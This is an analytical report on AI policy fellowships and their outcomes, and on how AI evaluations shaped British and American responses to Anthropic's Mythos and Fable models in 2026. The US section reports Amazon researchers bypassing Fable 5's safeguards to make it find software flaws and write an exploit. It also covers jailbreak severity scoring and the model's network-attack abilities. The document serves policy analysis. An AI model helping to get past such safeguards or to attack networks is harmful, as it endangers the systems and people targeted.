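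Stanford's Tech Ethics and Policy fellowship, which began in 2023, is much shorter, placing graduate students in ten-week summer jobs in Washington. Fellows must already have taken technical courses, and Stanford adds training in policy, according to Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* (2024). One of the 12 fellows in 2024, the computer science student Allison Jia, helped a Senate committee finish a bill on how federal agencies buy and use AI. She objected to a definition, and her colleagues changed the text after she researched it and presented her evidence. Stanford HAI reports that a fellow from the first cohort helped draft an executive order on AI.

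Jia used her technical knowledge to improve a recommendation, which is close to a bridging role, though her evidence was about wording rather than test results. Other fellows that summer worked on access to benefits and on workforce research. After the fellowship, Jia planned to keep building her technical expertise, with technology policy as a longer-term goal, and another fellow hoped to found a healthcare start-up.

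### Three months on a research project

GovAI, a think tank, runs research fellowships in London and Washington. Its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* pays fellows $21,000 for three months. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the subject, then choose a research question with their supervisor's help and write a report, article or opinion piece. They also attend workshops and sessions with policy experts. Applicants take a short abstract reasoning test and a paid work test, and have an interview. GovAI has no fixed requirement for technical or policy experience. Former fellows have joined governments, think tanks, AI companies and universities, though GovAI doesn't say how many went to each.

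The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) pays fellows $18,000 for three months and senior fellows $24,000, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. IAPS does not expect fellows to have technical expertise. The fellowship begins with two weeks in Washington, including training on AI systems, and then splits into two tracks. Research fellows write a substantial paper, while applied fellows do more day-to-day policy work, such as running workshops or helping with memos. More than half of the last cohort extended their stay by four to 12 weeks, which suggests that three months is often too short.

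IAPS has published what each of its first 12 fellows, from 2024, did next, which is more useful than a percentage. Going by IAPS's short biographies:

| Next step | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Joined a new organisation, or had arranged to | 7 |
| Continued with the work or studies they already had | 4 |
| Was looking for a role in British AI policy | 1 |

None of the seven joined a government. Three took jobs at The Future Society, the AI governance non-profit where they had spent their fellowships. Two of those jobs were close to a bridging role. Amin Oueslati was to write policy briefs on third-party involvement in model evaluations, and Jonathan Schmidt was to research how the EU should decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. The four who continued as before included a contractor at the US cybersecurity agency and a consultant at the UN's disarmament office, who both already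 worked in policy when they applied.

MATS mainly trains technical researchers but also has a policy and governance track. MATS says the programme lasts ten weeks and mentors expect products such as policy memos, comments on draft regulations and technical specifications. The intended readers include staff at government testing institutes. One stream, or group under a mentor, covers AI auditing, evaluation standards and governance. Another produces papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities, focusing on what AI companies can act on. The winter 2027 programme offers $19,200, free housing and meals, and $24,000 worth of computing, according to MATS.

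MATS tests applicants' technical skill only for some tracks. Everyone takes a 20-minute reasoning test that includes numeracy and probability. MATS then assesses the research judgement of people who apply to run experiments and gives some of them a coding test of three to five hours. Policy applicants go straight to choosing mentors, who may set their own work tests. Unless a mentor checks, MATS may therefore admit policy fellows who have never had to judge an experiment.

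### What the MATS survey can show

MATS reports that 75 per cent of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. It also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of the 123 voluntary responses. It warns that successful and engaged alumni were the most likely to reply.

The cohort figures add up to about 95 per cent of respondents working at an AI safety organisation, 20 points above the share for all alumni. The two measures use different definitions, but one would expect a gap in that direction if people with good news answered more often. About 81 per cent of respondents also appear to work at a leading AI company, so at least three-quarters would have to fall into both categories. In its own summary, MATS puts the share at AI safety organisations lower, at "50–80%+". The survey is therefore weak evidence even of where its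 respondents work.

MATS also asked alumni what they had gained. Thirty-two named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common single answer, but MATS concludes that connections and credentials mattered more, which is true only if the last three answers are added together. If the conclusion is right, fellowships are valuable partly because they persuade employers to trust people who could already do the work. MATS does not give separate results for policy fellows, whose careers may look quite different.

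### Short courses and a competition

BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses on AI technology and governance for people who want to learn about the field or move into it. These courses are too short to replace being corrected by an experienced tester.

Horizon also trains people who aren't ready for a placement. Its Career Accelerator runs from September to May. Participants get a mentor who has worked in policy and attend online sessions on working in Congress, agencies or think tanks, according to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). One participant moved into a policy career within months, after expecting it to take years.

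Horizon's summer workshop in Washington is shorter still. Nearly 90 per cent of participants left more excited about a policy career, according to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026), and some from the previous year now work at or with CAISI, one of the few employers where they could see evaluations first-hand. But Horizon doesn't say how many, and people who attend a policy workshop were probably already considering the career.

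In February 2026, the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting ran a competition for policy advice that an official could read in 15 minutes, on the assumption that the official would then have 48 hours to make a recommendation. The centre supplied forecasts for five AI scenarios, on subjects such as autonomous weapons and effects on jobs. Entrants used a four-page template like those that British officials submit to political leaders, and each had to set out the options and recommend one to a named leader.

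The competition drew 29 entries, graded by judges with experience in fields including national security, energy and AI policy. The organisers put all the entries online and singled out several, including papers on India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market, British doctrine on autonomous weapons, and the prevention of deaths from biological accidents involving language models. When the results came out, the organisers still had to get the best papers to the officials they were meant for. The competition showed that people will write this kind of advice when asked, but it did not show whether officials will use it.

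The competition's organiser thought most AI policy papers were poor because they review the technical risks and avoid the hardest questions of implementation. The organiser also leads discussion groups for BlueDot, where the most common problem participants raise is what to do after the course. The competition gives them a low-commitment way to find out whether they like the work and are good at it. It also accepts people who cannot move to Washington.

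Entrants started from forecasts, which had already turned the technical evidence into probabilities. They practised setting out options and making a recommendation, but did not have to judge whether a test result was credible. The centre could add that step by replacing one forecast with a real evaluation report and asking an evaluator to mark the interpretation and an official to mark the advice.

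### Does any programme teach both halves?

Several of these programmes let participants interpret an evaluation and then write a recommendation based on it, but none of their published terms require every participant to do so.

| Programme | Length and pay | Main thing it teaches | When one person would do both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 6 or 12 months; $78,000 to $190,000 or more | How government works | If the host office handles test results |
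| TechCongress | 10 or 12 months; about $78,000 or $97,000 a year | How Congress works | If the member or committee works on AI testing |
| Stanford | 10 weeks | How policy is made, through a summer job | If the host office handles test results |
| GovAI, Washington | 3 months; $21,000 | Policy research | If the fellow chooses such a project |
| IAPS | 3 months; $18,000 or $24,000 | Policy research or practice | If the supervisor's work involves evaluations |
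| MATS policy track | 10 weeks; $19,200 and housing | Governance research | Most likely in the stream on auditing and evaluation standards |
| Horizon Career Accelerator | 9 months, part-time | How to start a policy career | Not part of the course |
| Swift Centre competition | One four-page paper | Writing advice | Never, because entrants start from forecasts |

The MATS stream comes closest to combining evaluation and policy, because its subject is evaluation and the track's products include policy memos. Even there, a fellow might spend ten weeks comparing auditing laws without reading a transcript. In the other research fellowships, the combination depends on the individual. Keaton Lee, a 2026 IAPS fellow, is studying how quickly AI models are saturating biology benchmarks, meaning they score too high for the tests to tell them apart, and what this implies for policy decisions. Lee's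 project connects the two fields, but Lee is an engineer who already had a master's degree in public policy and experience drafting policy, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*.

Two others in the same cohort came from work close to evaluations. Ben Carroll works on national security policy at UK AISI, and Tom Steer had advised the institute on its tests for misuse. A fellowship may give such people time, contacts and a reason to write, but they learned to combine testing and policy elsewhere.

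Some people learn the technical and policy sides of the work through several programmes. Severin Field, a computer scientist, went through MATS before joining IAPS. Calvin Duff built neural networks at a NASA research centre, later spent ten years in the British Foreign Office, and held a GovAI fellowship before IAPS. This route takes longer than any single programme, and people must be able to afford to live on a stipend for several months more than once.

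### How much does a programme add?

The outcome figures cover what alumni do, but a programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between that and what they would have done without it. Suppose 80 per cent of a programme's alumni stay in the field, and 50 per cent of all its alumni would have entered it anyway. The programme then added 30 people to the field for every 100 fellows. It may have helped the other 50 get a better first job, but it did not bring them into the field.

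A programme that picks keener applicants will see more of them stay in the field, but more of them would also have entered it without the programme. Horizon deliberately selects people who are willing to work for public-sector salaries, Zwetsloot said. That is a good way to choose future officials, but it makes the 90 per cent figure harder to interpret. MATS's 75 per cent would be a gain of 45 points if 30 per cent of its alumni would have entered the field anyway, but only 5 points if 70 per cent would have.

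Nobody has published an estimate of how much an AI policy programme changes its fellows' careers, but there is a good one for public-service fellowships. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* covers more than 2,000 applicants to four American programmes and compares fellows with finalists who were not selected. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job. The gap narrowed later but was still significant eight years after the fellowship began. The finalists who missed out were no more likely to be unemployed, but they more often went into universities, consulting, law and business.

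The comparison is much better than a survey of alumni because both groups wanted the fellowship and got far enough to be considered for it. The People Lab also compared how each group's employment changed over time, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between them. But if selectors were good at spotting applicants who were about to move towards government work anyway, some of the 30 points is due to selection rather than the fellowship.

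The result may not carry over to AI policy either. None of the four programmes specialised in technology. AI experts have better-paid alternatives than most public servants, so more of them might leave without a fellowship, which would make the effect larger. But an applicant rejected by one AI programme can try several others. MATS says it routinely accepts people who had applied many times before, so a study of its rejected applicants would include some who later became fellows. Each programme could also claim Field or Duff as its own success, so adding up the programmes' figures would count them twice.

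Horizon spends $150,000 on each fellow for the year, made up of $130,000 in pay, $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development. If the fellowship raises the share of fellows who end up in policy by 30 percentage points, each additional person in policy costs $500,000, excluding training and staff. If it raises the share by 10 points, each costs $1.5 million. The host office also gets a year of work from the fellow, so only part of this is a recruitment cost.

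The calculation also assumes that alumni don't take jobs other people would have filled. If the number of posts is fixed, a programme that adds 30 people to the field may displace 30 others, and the public then gains only to the extent that the newcomers do the work better. A fellowship that comes with its own salary avoids this problem while it lasts, because it creates a post that would not otherwise exist.

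### Real policy work or a project of one's own?

The hiring managers MATS interviewed preferred to place newcomers in working offices rather than have them write policy projects alone. Similarly, IAPS usually assigns fellows to work their supervisor is already doing, and accepts only a few independent proposals in each cohort. GovAI gives its fellows more freedom to choose what they work on.

All three fellows in the first IAPS cohort who worked at The Future Society got jobs there, which is a small piece of evidence for the hiring managers' view. The Future Society had already seen their work. A newcomer in an office also learns which objections defeat a proposal, while someone writing alone may not hear them until after publication, if at all.

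Fellows placed in an office learn the work that office does. Most congressional staff will not handle a model evaluation in a typical month, so a fellow there could become very good at hearings without learning anything about elicitation. A three-month research project on one question gives participants time to read the test reports properly and talk to the people who ran the tests. It also produces a public document that employers can read, unlike private memos.

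A placement at CAISI, or on a ministry team that reads CAISI's reports, would give a fellow both kinds of experience. Fellows elsewhere would get some of the benefits of both by writing a project for a particular official who agrees at the start to read it and respond.

### Who pays for fellows in Congress?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million in 2017. Critics feared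 that the fellows would focus Congress on long-term dangers rather than on rules that would constrain AI companies now.

The arrangement is legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay people who work temporarily in government. Lazzaro called the influence covert, which is too strong, because Open Philanthropy had announced its first 15 fellows on its website. Open Philanthropy later stopped running the programme, according to its *Technology Policy Fellowship*, and Horizon became an independent organisation.

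Zwetsloot replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon had always worked independently of Open Philanthropy, takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want a particular policy outcome. Fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. He added that people who have worked at AI companies are sometimes those companies' harshest critics.

The argument returned in 2025 over export controls on advanced chips, which many people in Open Philanthropy's circle support. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority for such chips. His office did not answer a question about whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project on Government Oversight,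 called the placements a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum. By the newspaper's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have written essays against the more apocalyptic views of AI.

None of this shows that a donor told a fellow what to recommend. The better objection is that a funder that pays for AI and biosecurity experts decides that Congress will have more staff on those issues than on, say, AI and housing. Zwetsloot's response that hosts set the agenda doesn't fully answer this objection, but it has some force because each office chooses whether to accept a fellow.

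Limits on any one donor's share would help. TechCongress takes no corporate money, and no funder provides more than 20 per cent of its budget. Horizon's early funding was much more concentrated. Open Philanthropy gave almost $3 million for the first class of fellows, and Good Ventures, another Moskovitz organisation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Corporate money creates a more direct conflict of interest. Five companies, including OpenAI and Google, supplied about 35 per cent of the funds for the AI fellows that the American Association for the Advancement of Science sent to Congress, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*.

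These conflicts matter more in a bridging role than in most placements. A fellow who briefs a senator on a test of OpenAI's model has to say how dangerous the result is and which companies should bear the cost of a response. The senator should know who pays the fellow and where the fellow worked before. Zwetsloot himself doesn't regard fellowships as a long-term solution, because they are too small and the government needs permanent experts on its own staff. If Congress paid for the posts, it could still hire people Horizon had trained, without a donor paying their salaries.

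## Would more such people change what governments decide?

Training more people to translate AI evaluations into policy makes most sense if a lack of such people is why evaluations fail to shape policy. Two episodes in 2026 test that assumption. Each involved Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and a government with capable testers of its own. British ministers cited their testers' findings within days. In the United States, officials forced newer versions of the model offline, apparently with little regard for their testers' work.

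The British and American cases differ in several ways, so they are not a controlled comparison. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and did not release to the public. The American dispute was about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of a newer model released in June. British testers asked how well a model could attack computer networks, whereas American officials worried that users could bypass a model's safeguards. Sending a letter to businesses is also much easier than shutting down a product.

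### Britain, April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The UK's AI Security Institute, the only government body outside the United States with access, published its findings six days later, according to The New York Times. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

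The model finished that attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it initial access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

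On 15 April two ministers cited the institute's work in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre. Six days later the communications regulator, Ofcom, sent operators of essential services a letter titled *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026). Ofcom told them to assess the risks from the new models and act on them under their existing security duties, and said it would contact them to check their progress.

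Security experts used the findings both to warn of the risks and to calm the debate. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor quoted in The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*, welcomed the evaluation's "rigorous realism". He compared Mythos to a striker who scores easily against teams with no goalkeeper but has yet to face a good goalkeeper.

### How the finding changed on the way

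Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. Black cited the same evaluation but wrote "incrementally more capable", then called the change a clear escalation. Both descriptions have some basis, because the institute reported continued improvement on the hacking exercises and significant improvement on the simulated attacks. Still, companies that received different letters would get different ideas of how worried to be.

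The ministers did not mention that the simulated network had no defenders. They also wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the institute's February estimate was 4.7 months, and only for cyber tasks. Doubling every four months produces an eightfold increase over a year, compared with nearly sixfold at 4.7 months. The ministers may have had a newer figure, since Mythos Preview had beaten the February trend.

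In a joint statement, the FCA (Britain's financial conduct regulator), the Bank of England and the Treasury went further, saying that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve. The statement does not name UK AISI, so the claim may rest on other evidence, but tests against undefended networks do not establish it.

Someone in a bridging role could have caught most of this in an afternoon, though the corrections would probably not have changed the advice. The ministers described their three steps as the same measures companies should take against ordinary cyber threats. A company with weak passwords should fix them whether the model succeeds 7 or 65 per cent of the time. Anthropic's announcement had also caused alarm on its own, and the governor of the Bank of England had warned of risks to the financial system, so ministers might have written to businesses without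 any evaluation. The institute's evaluation did give them a source other than the company selling the model.

### The United States, June 2026

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, and a week later Anthropic released its new models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) supply most of what happened next:

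- **9 June.** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for defensive work.
- **11 June.** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, so that it identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code to exploit one.
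- **12 June.** The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.
- **Late June.** Anthropic's engineers worked on the safeguards with officials in Washington. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June.** The department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

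According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. A source close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to comply. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

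CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that this work had little influence on the ban, which came out of a contest among people with access to the president. The testers gained influence afterwards, once politicians had asked them a question they could answer by testing. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes.

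Before the ban, nobody seems to have settled the more basic question of whether Amazon's method gave attackers anything new. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside security experts made a similar point in an open letter. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also said that the abilities in Amazon's report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

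The government's best argument was that a hole in Fable's safeguards is more serious because the model behind them is stronger. An official said no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. That is a good reason to look hard for a wider hole, but Amazon's finding was weak evidence that one existed. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

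An adviser who understood evaluations would have asked for the comparison with other models straight away. But to change the decision, they would have had to reach Bessent or Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick between Thursday's call and Friday's letter. Capability tests also could not have addressed some of the officials' motives. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected a Chinese group had used the model, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Others were angry with the company. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official described colleagues who had argued for giving Anthropic a chance and now regretted it.

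### Testers who cannot publish

Outsiders know CAISI's opinion of the safeguards only from people with a stake in it. A US official said that CAISI had found the first fixes inadequate. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the system was strong overall but wanted one weakness fixed. CAISI has published nothing that would settle the question.

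In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials took this as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. The order required the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, which some in the administration thought CAISI was already doing.

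There is a good reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But the halt on publishing covered CAISI's assessments in general. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the Republican senator supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He said CAISI's public work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

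The halt was still in force in November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), but the office's partners have had more freedom. In October, Scale AI released a 600-question chemistry benchmark that it had developed with the office (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). The administration had finished its framework for voluntary reviews of new models by August, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials would not comment on whether they planned to publish it.

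A think-tank analyst or research fellow can interpret a published evaluation and send a memo to Congress. But if the important tests are classified, only people with security clearance can interpret them, so training more people without clearance would not change what the government decides.

### Four explanations

Evaluations might fail to shape policy for lack of skilled people, legal authority or political will, or because the results are too weak to act on. Whether more skilled people would change what governments decide depends on which of these is the cause.

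| Explanation | Britain, April | United States, June |
|---|---|---|
| Too few skilled people | Did not delay action, though the finding lost accuracy as officials passed it on | CAISI had skilled testers, but they were on the edge of the decision to impose the ban |
| No legal authority | None over Anthropic; some over firms that hackers might attack | Enough to take the models offline; no duty to consult the testers |
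| No political will | Ministers were ready to give advice that cost them little | Strong will to act, little to wait for evidence or publish it |
| Results too weak | Strong enough for basic security advice | Amazon's evidence was weak, but the response was drastic |

The two countries differed more in access to decision-makers than in skill, which was not the main obstacle in either. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so one person connected the testers to the top of government. Britain's shortage was lower down, in the offices that turned the evaluation into letters for companies. More people who can read evaluations would help there, mainly by making the letters more accurate.

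The American case shows that a government can have legal power without a process for using it well. The Commerce Department could stop access to a product in an evening, yet Transformer points out that nobody in government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that without a clear, binding process the government will keep acting case by case. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, called this approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in CyberScoop's report, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described it as volatile. A rule requiring a written opinion from CAISI before any order to stop access would have given its testers a say, although a determined president could still ignore it.

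A regulator with legal authority can turn a warning into a requirement. In July, the European Central Bank cited an EU law on digital resilience and told the largest banks to submit plans by 31 October for defending themselves against AI-driven attacks, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026). It can use the plans to check whether banks have done what they promised. British financial authorities asked for similar precautions, but said their statement was not intended to introduce new expectations.

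Weak results do matter when a decision would impose a large burden. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* quotes sceptics who noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had led to no catastrophe. A government that wanted to restrict Mythos Preview alone would have had to answer that objection, but one that wanted companies to update their software would not.

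These judgements rest on two cases, and much of the American evidence comes from anonymous officials who were competing for control of the subject. CAISI may have had more influence in private than anyone has reported.

### Do test results still persuade officials?

Some AI safety campaigners think that scientific findings cannot replace advocacy. They say that politicians know too little about advanced AI to interpret results unaided, so a finding must come with a policy, a means of enforcement and public support. Others in the field concluded in early 2025, when the American government had turned against AI regulation, that evaluations had stopped influencing policy. These are the impressions of people close to the debate, and they are weaker evidence than a study.

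One reply is that governments are not the only readers of evaluations. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents on their 2026 models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found. The institute can therefore make a model safer without persuading a minister. Officials have also changed their position. The administration that came to office promising to remove barriers to AI was ordering classified tests 17 months later. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos AI model triggers global cyber risk review* reports that financial regulators in several countries took an interest in Mythos after UK AISI's findings.

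Amazon's report is the hardest case for the pessimists to explain. It was in effect a small evaluation, and the White House acted on it in about a day. But the Treasury Secretary heard about it by phone from a chief executive he knew, and it described something concrete that had gone wrong, which a benchmark score rarely does. This suggests that officials can be persuaded, and that the greater danger is that they will read too much into a vivid result. People in a bridging role would do what the campaigners themselves advise, which is to attach a recommendation to each finding.

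### Teams, standards and AI readers

A government might need fewer people with both skills if it arranged the work differently. Testers and officials can work in one team, as they did in the congressional trial that paired researchers with legislative staff. CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce brings experts from several agencies into its evaluations, and Edwards reports that they can take part in classified settings too. During the June dispute, the developer supplied much of the interpretation. Axios describes Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown going through how the models behaved under stress, line by line, with government specialists. That helped to end the dispute, but a government that depends on such help is relying on a company to explain its own product.

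The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside testing. An official who knew that a test met it would have less need to investigate who paid the testers and what they could see. But the standard would not have settled whether Black should write "substantially" or "incrementally", because that depends on what the results mean, not on how the testers worked.

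Anthropic has proposed a second kind of standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, after complaining that governments have no agreed basis for deciding when a jailbreak requires action. It would score each one on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
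- How easily could someone find it?

Amazon's method would score low on the first question if Anthropic's comparison is right. Someone could have told Bessent that score in one sentence. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models, so someone outside them would have to check both the scale and each score. The government would still have to decide how high a score justifies taking a product away from its users.

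AI models could also read evaluations for officials. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings, which is most of what a minister needs from someone interpreting an evaluation. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a second model to check the first may not help much.

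Epoch's tasks were not briefings for ministers, and summarising a finished evaluation is probably easier than finding what matters in fresh research. The human standard is also modest, since the British ministers did not mention that the test had no defenders. Models are improving quickly, so the finding may not hold for long. For now, it is safer to use them for narrower tasks. An official could ask a model whether a report gives the number of attempts, the testers' budget and a human baseline, or have it compare a draft letter with the evaluation and mark every claim that has changed. A person can check each answer against the text. As a precaution, officials could also avoid using a developer's model to interpret tests of that developer's models.

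### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

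These arrangements should produce evidence that is better but harder to interpret. An outsider can look up the questions in a public benchmark, but someone reading an evaluator's report on internal monitoring has to ask what the agreed scope left out, whether a redaction removed something important, and how much the conclusion depends on records nobody else can see. Two groups at the same company may reach different verdicts because they examined different things. METR and Anthropic have already reached the same verdict for different reasons.

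Test results are also taking longer to read. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made along the way. Testers have to look at every step, and an official needs someone who can tell which steps matter.

A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change and employs people to read the examiner's reports, but METR works for no regulator. Its findings go to the company and the public, and the Associated Press notes that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or do without their evaluations. A bill drafted in Congress would require leading developers to have a licensed auditor but, as written, would not make them follow the auditor's advice, according to Transformer. Until a law does more, the effect of a warning from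 inside a laboratory will depend on whether officials read it, understand its limits and find a power they can use to act on it.

Embedding also draws on the same small pool of people. METR had about 31 staff in the September 2025 count, so placing six people inside one company is a large commitment, even if METR has grown since. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic or OpenAI have less time to brief ministers or correct newcomers' early work. The experience could eventually make some of them excellent advisers, if governments can hire them afterwards and will trust people who have worked so closely with the companies.
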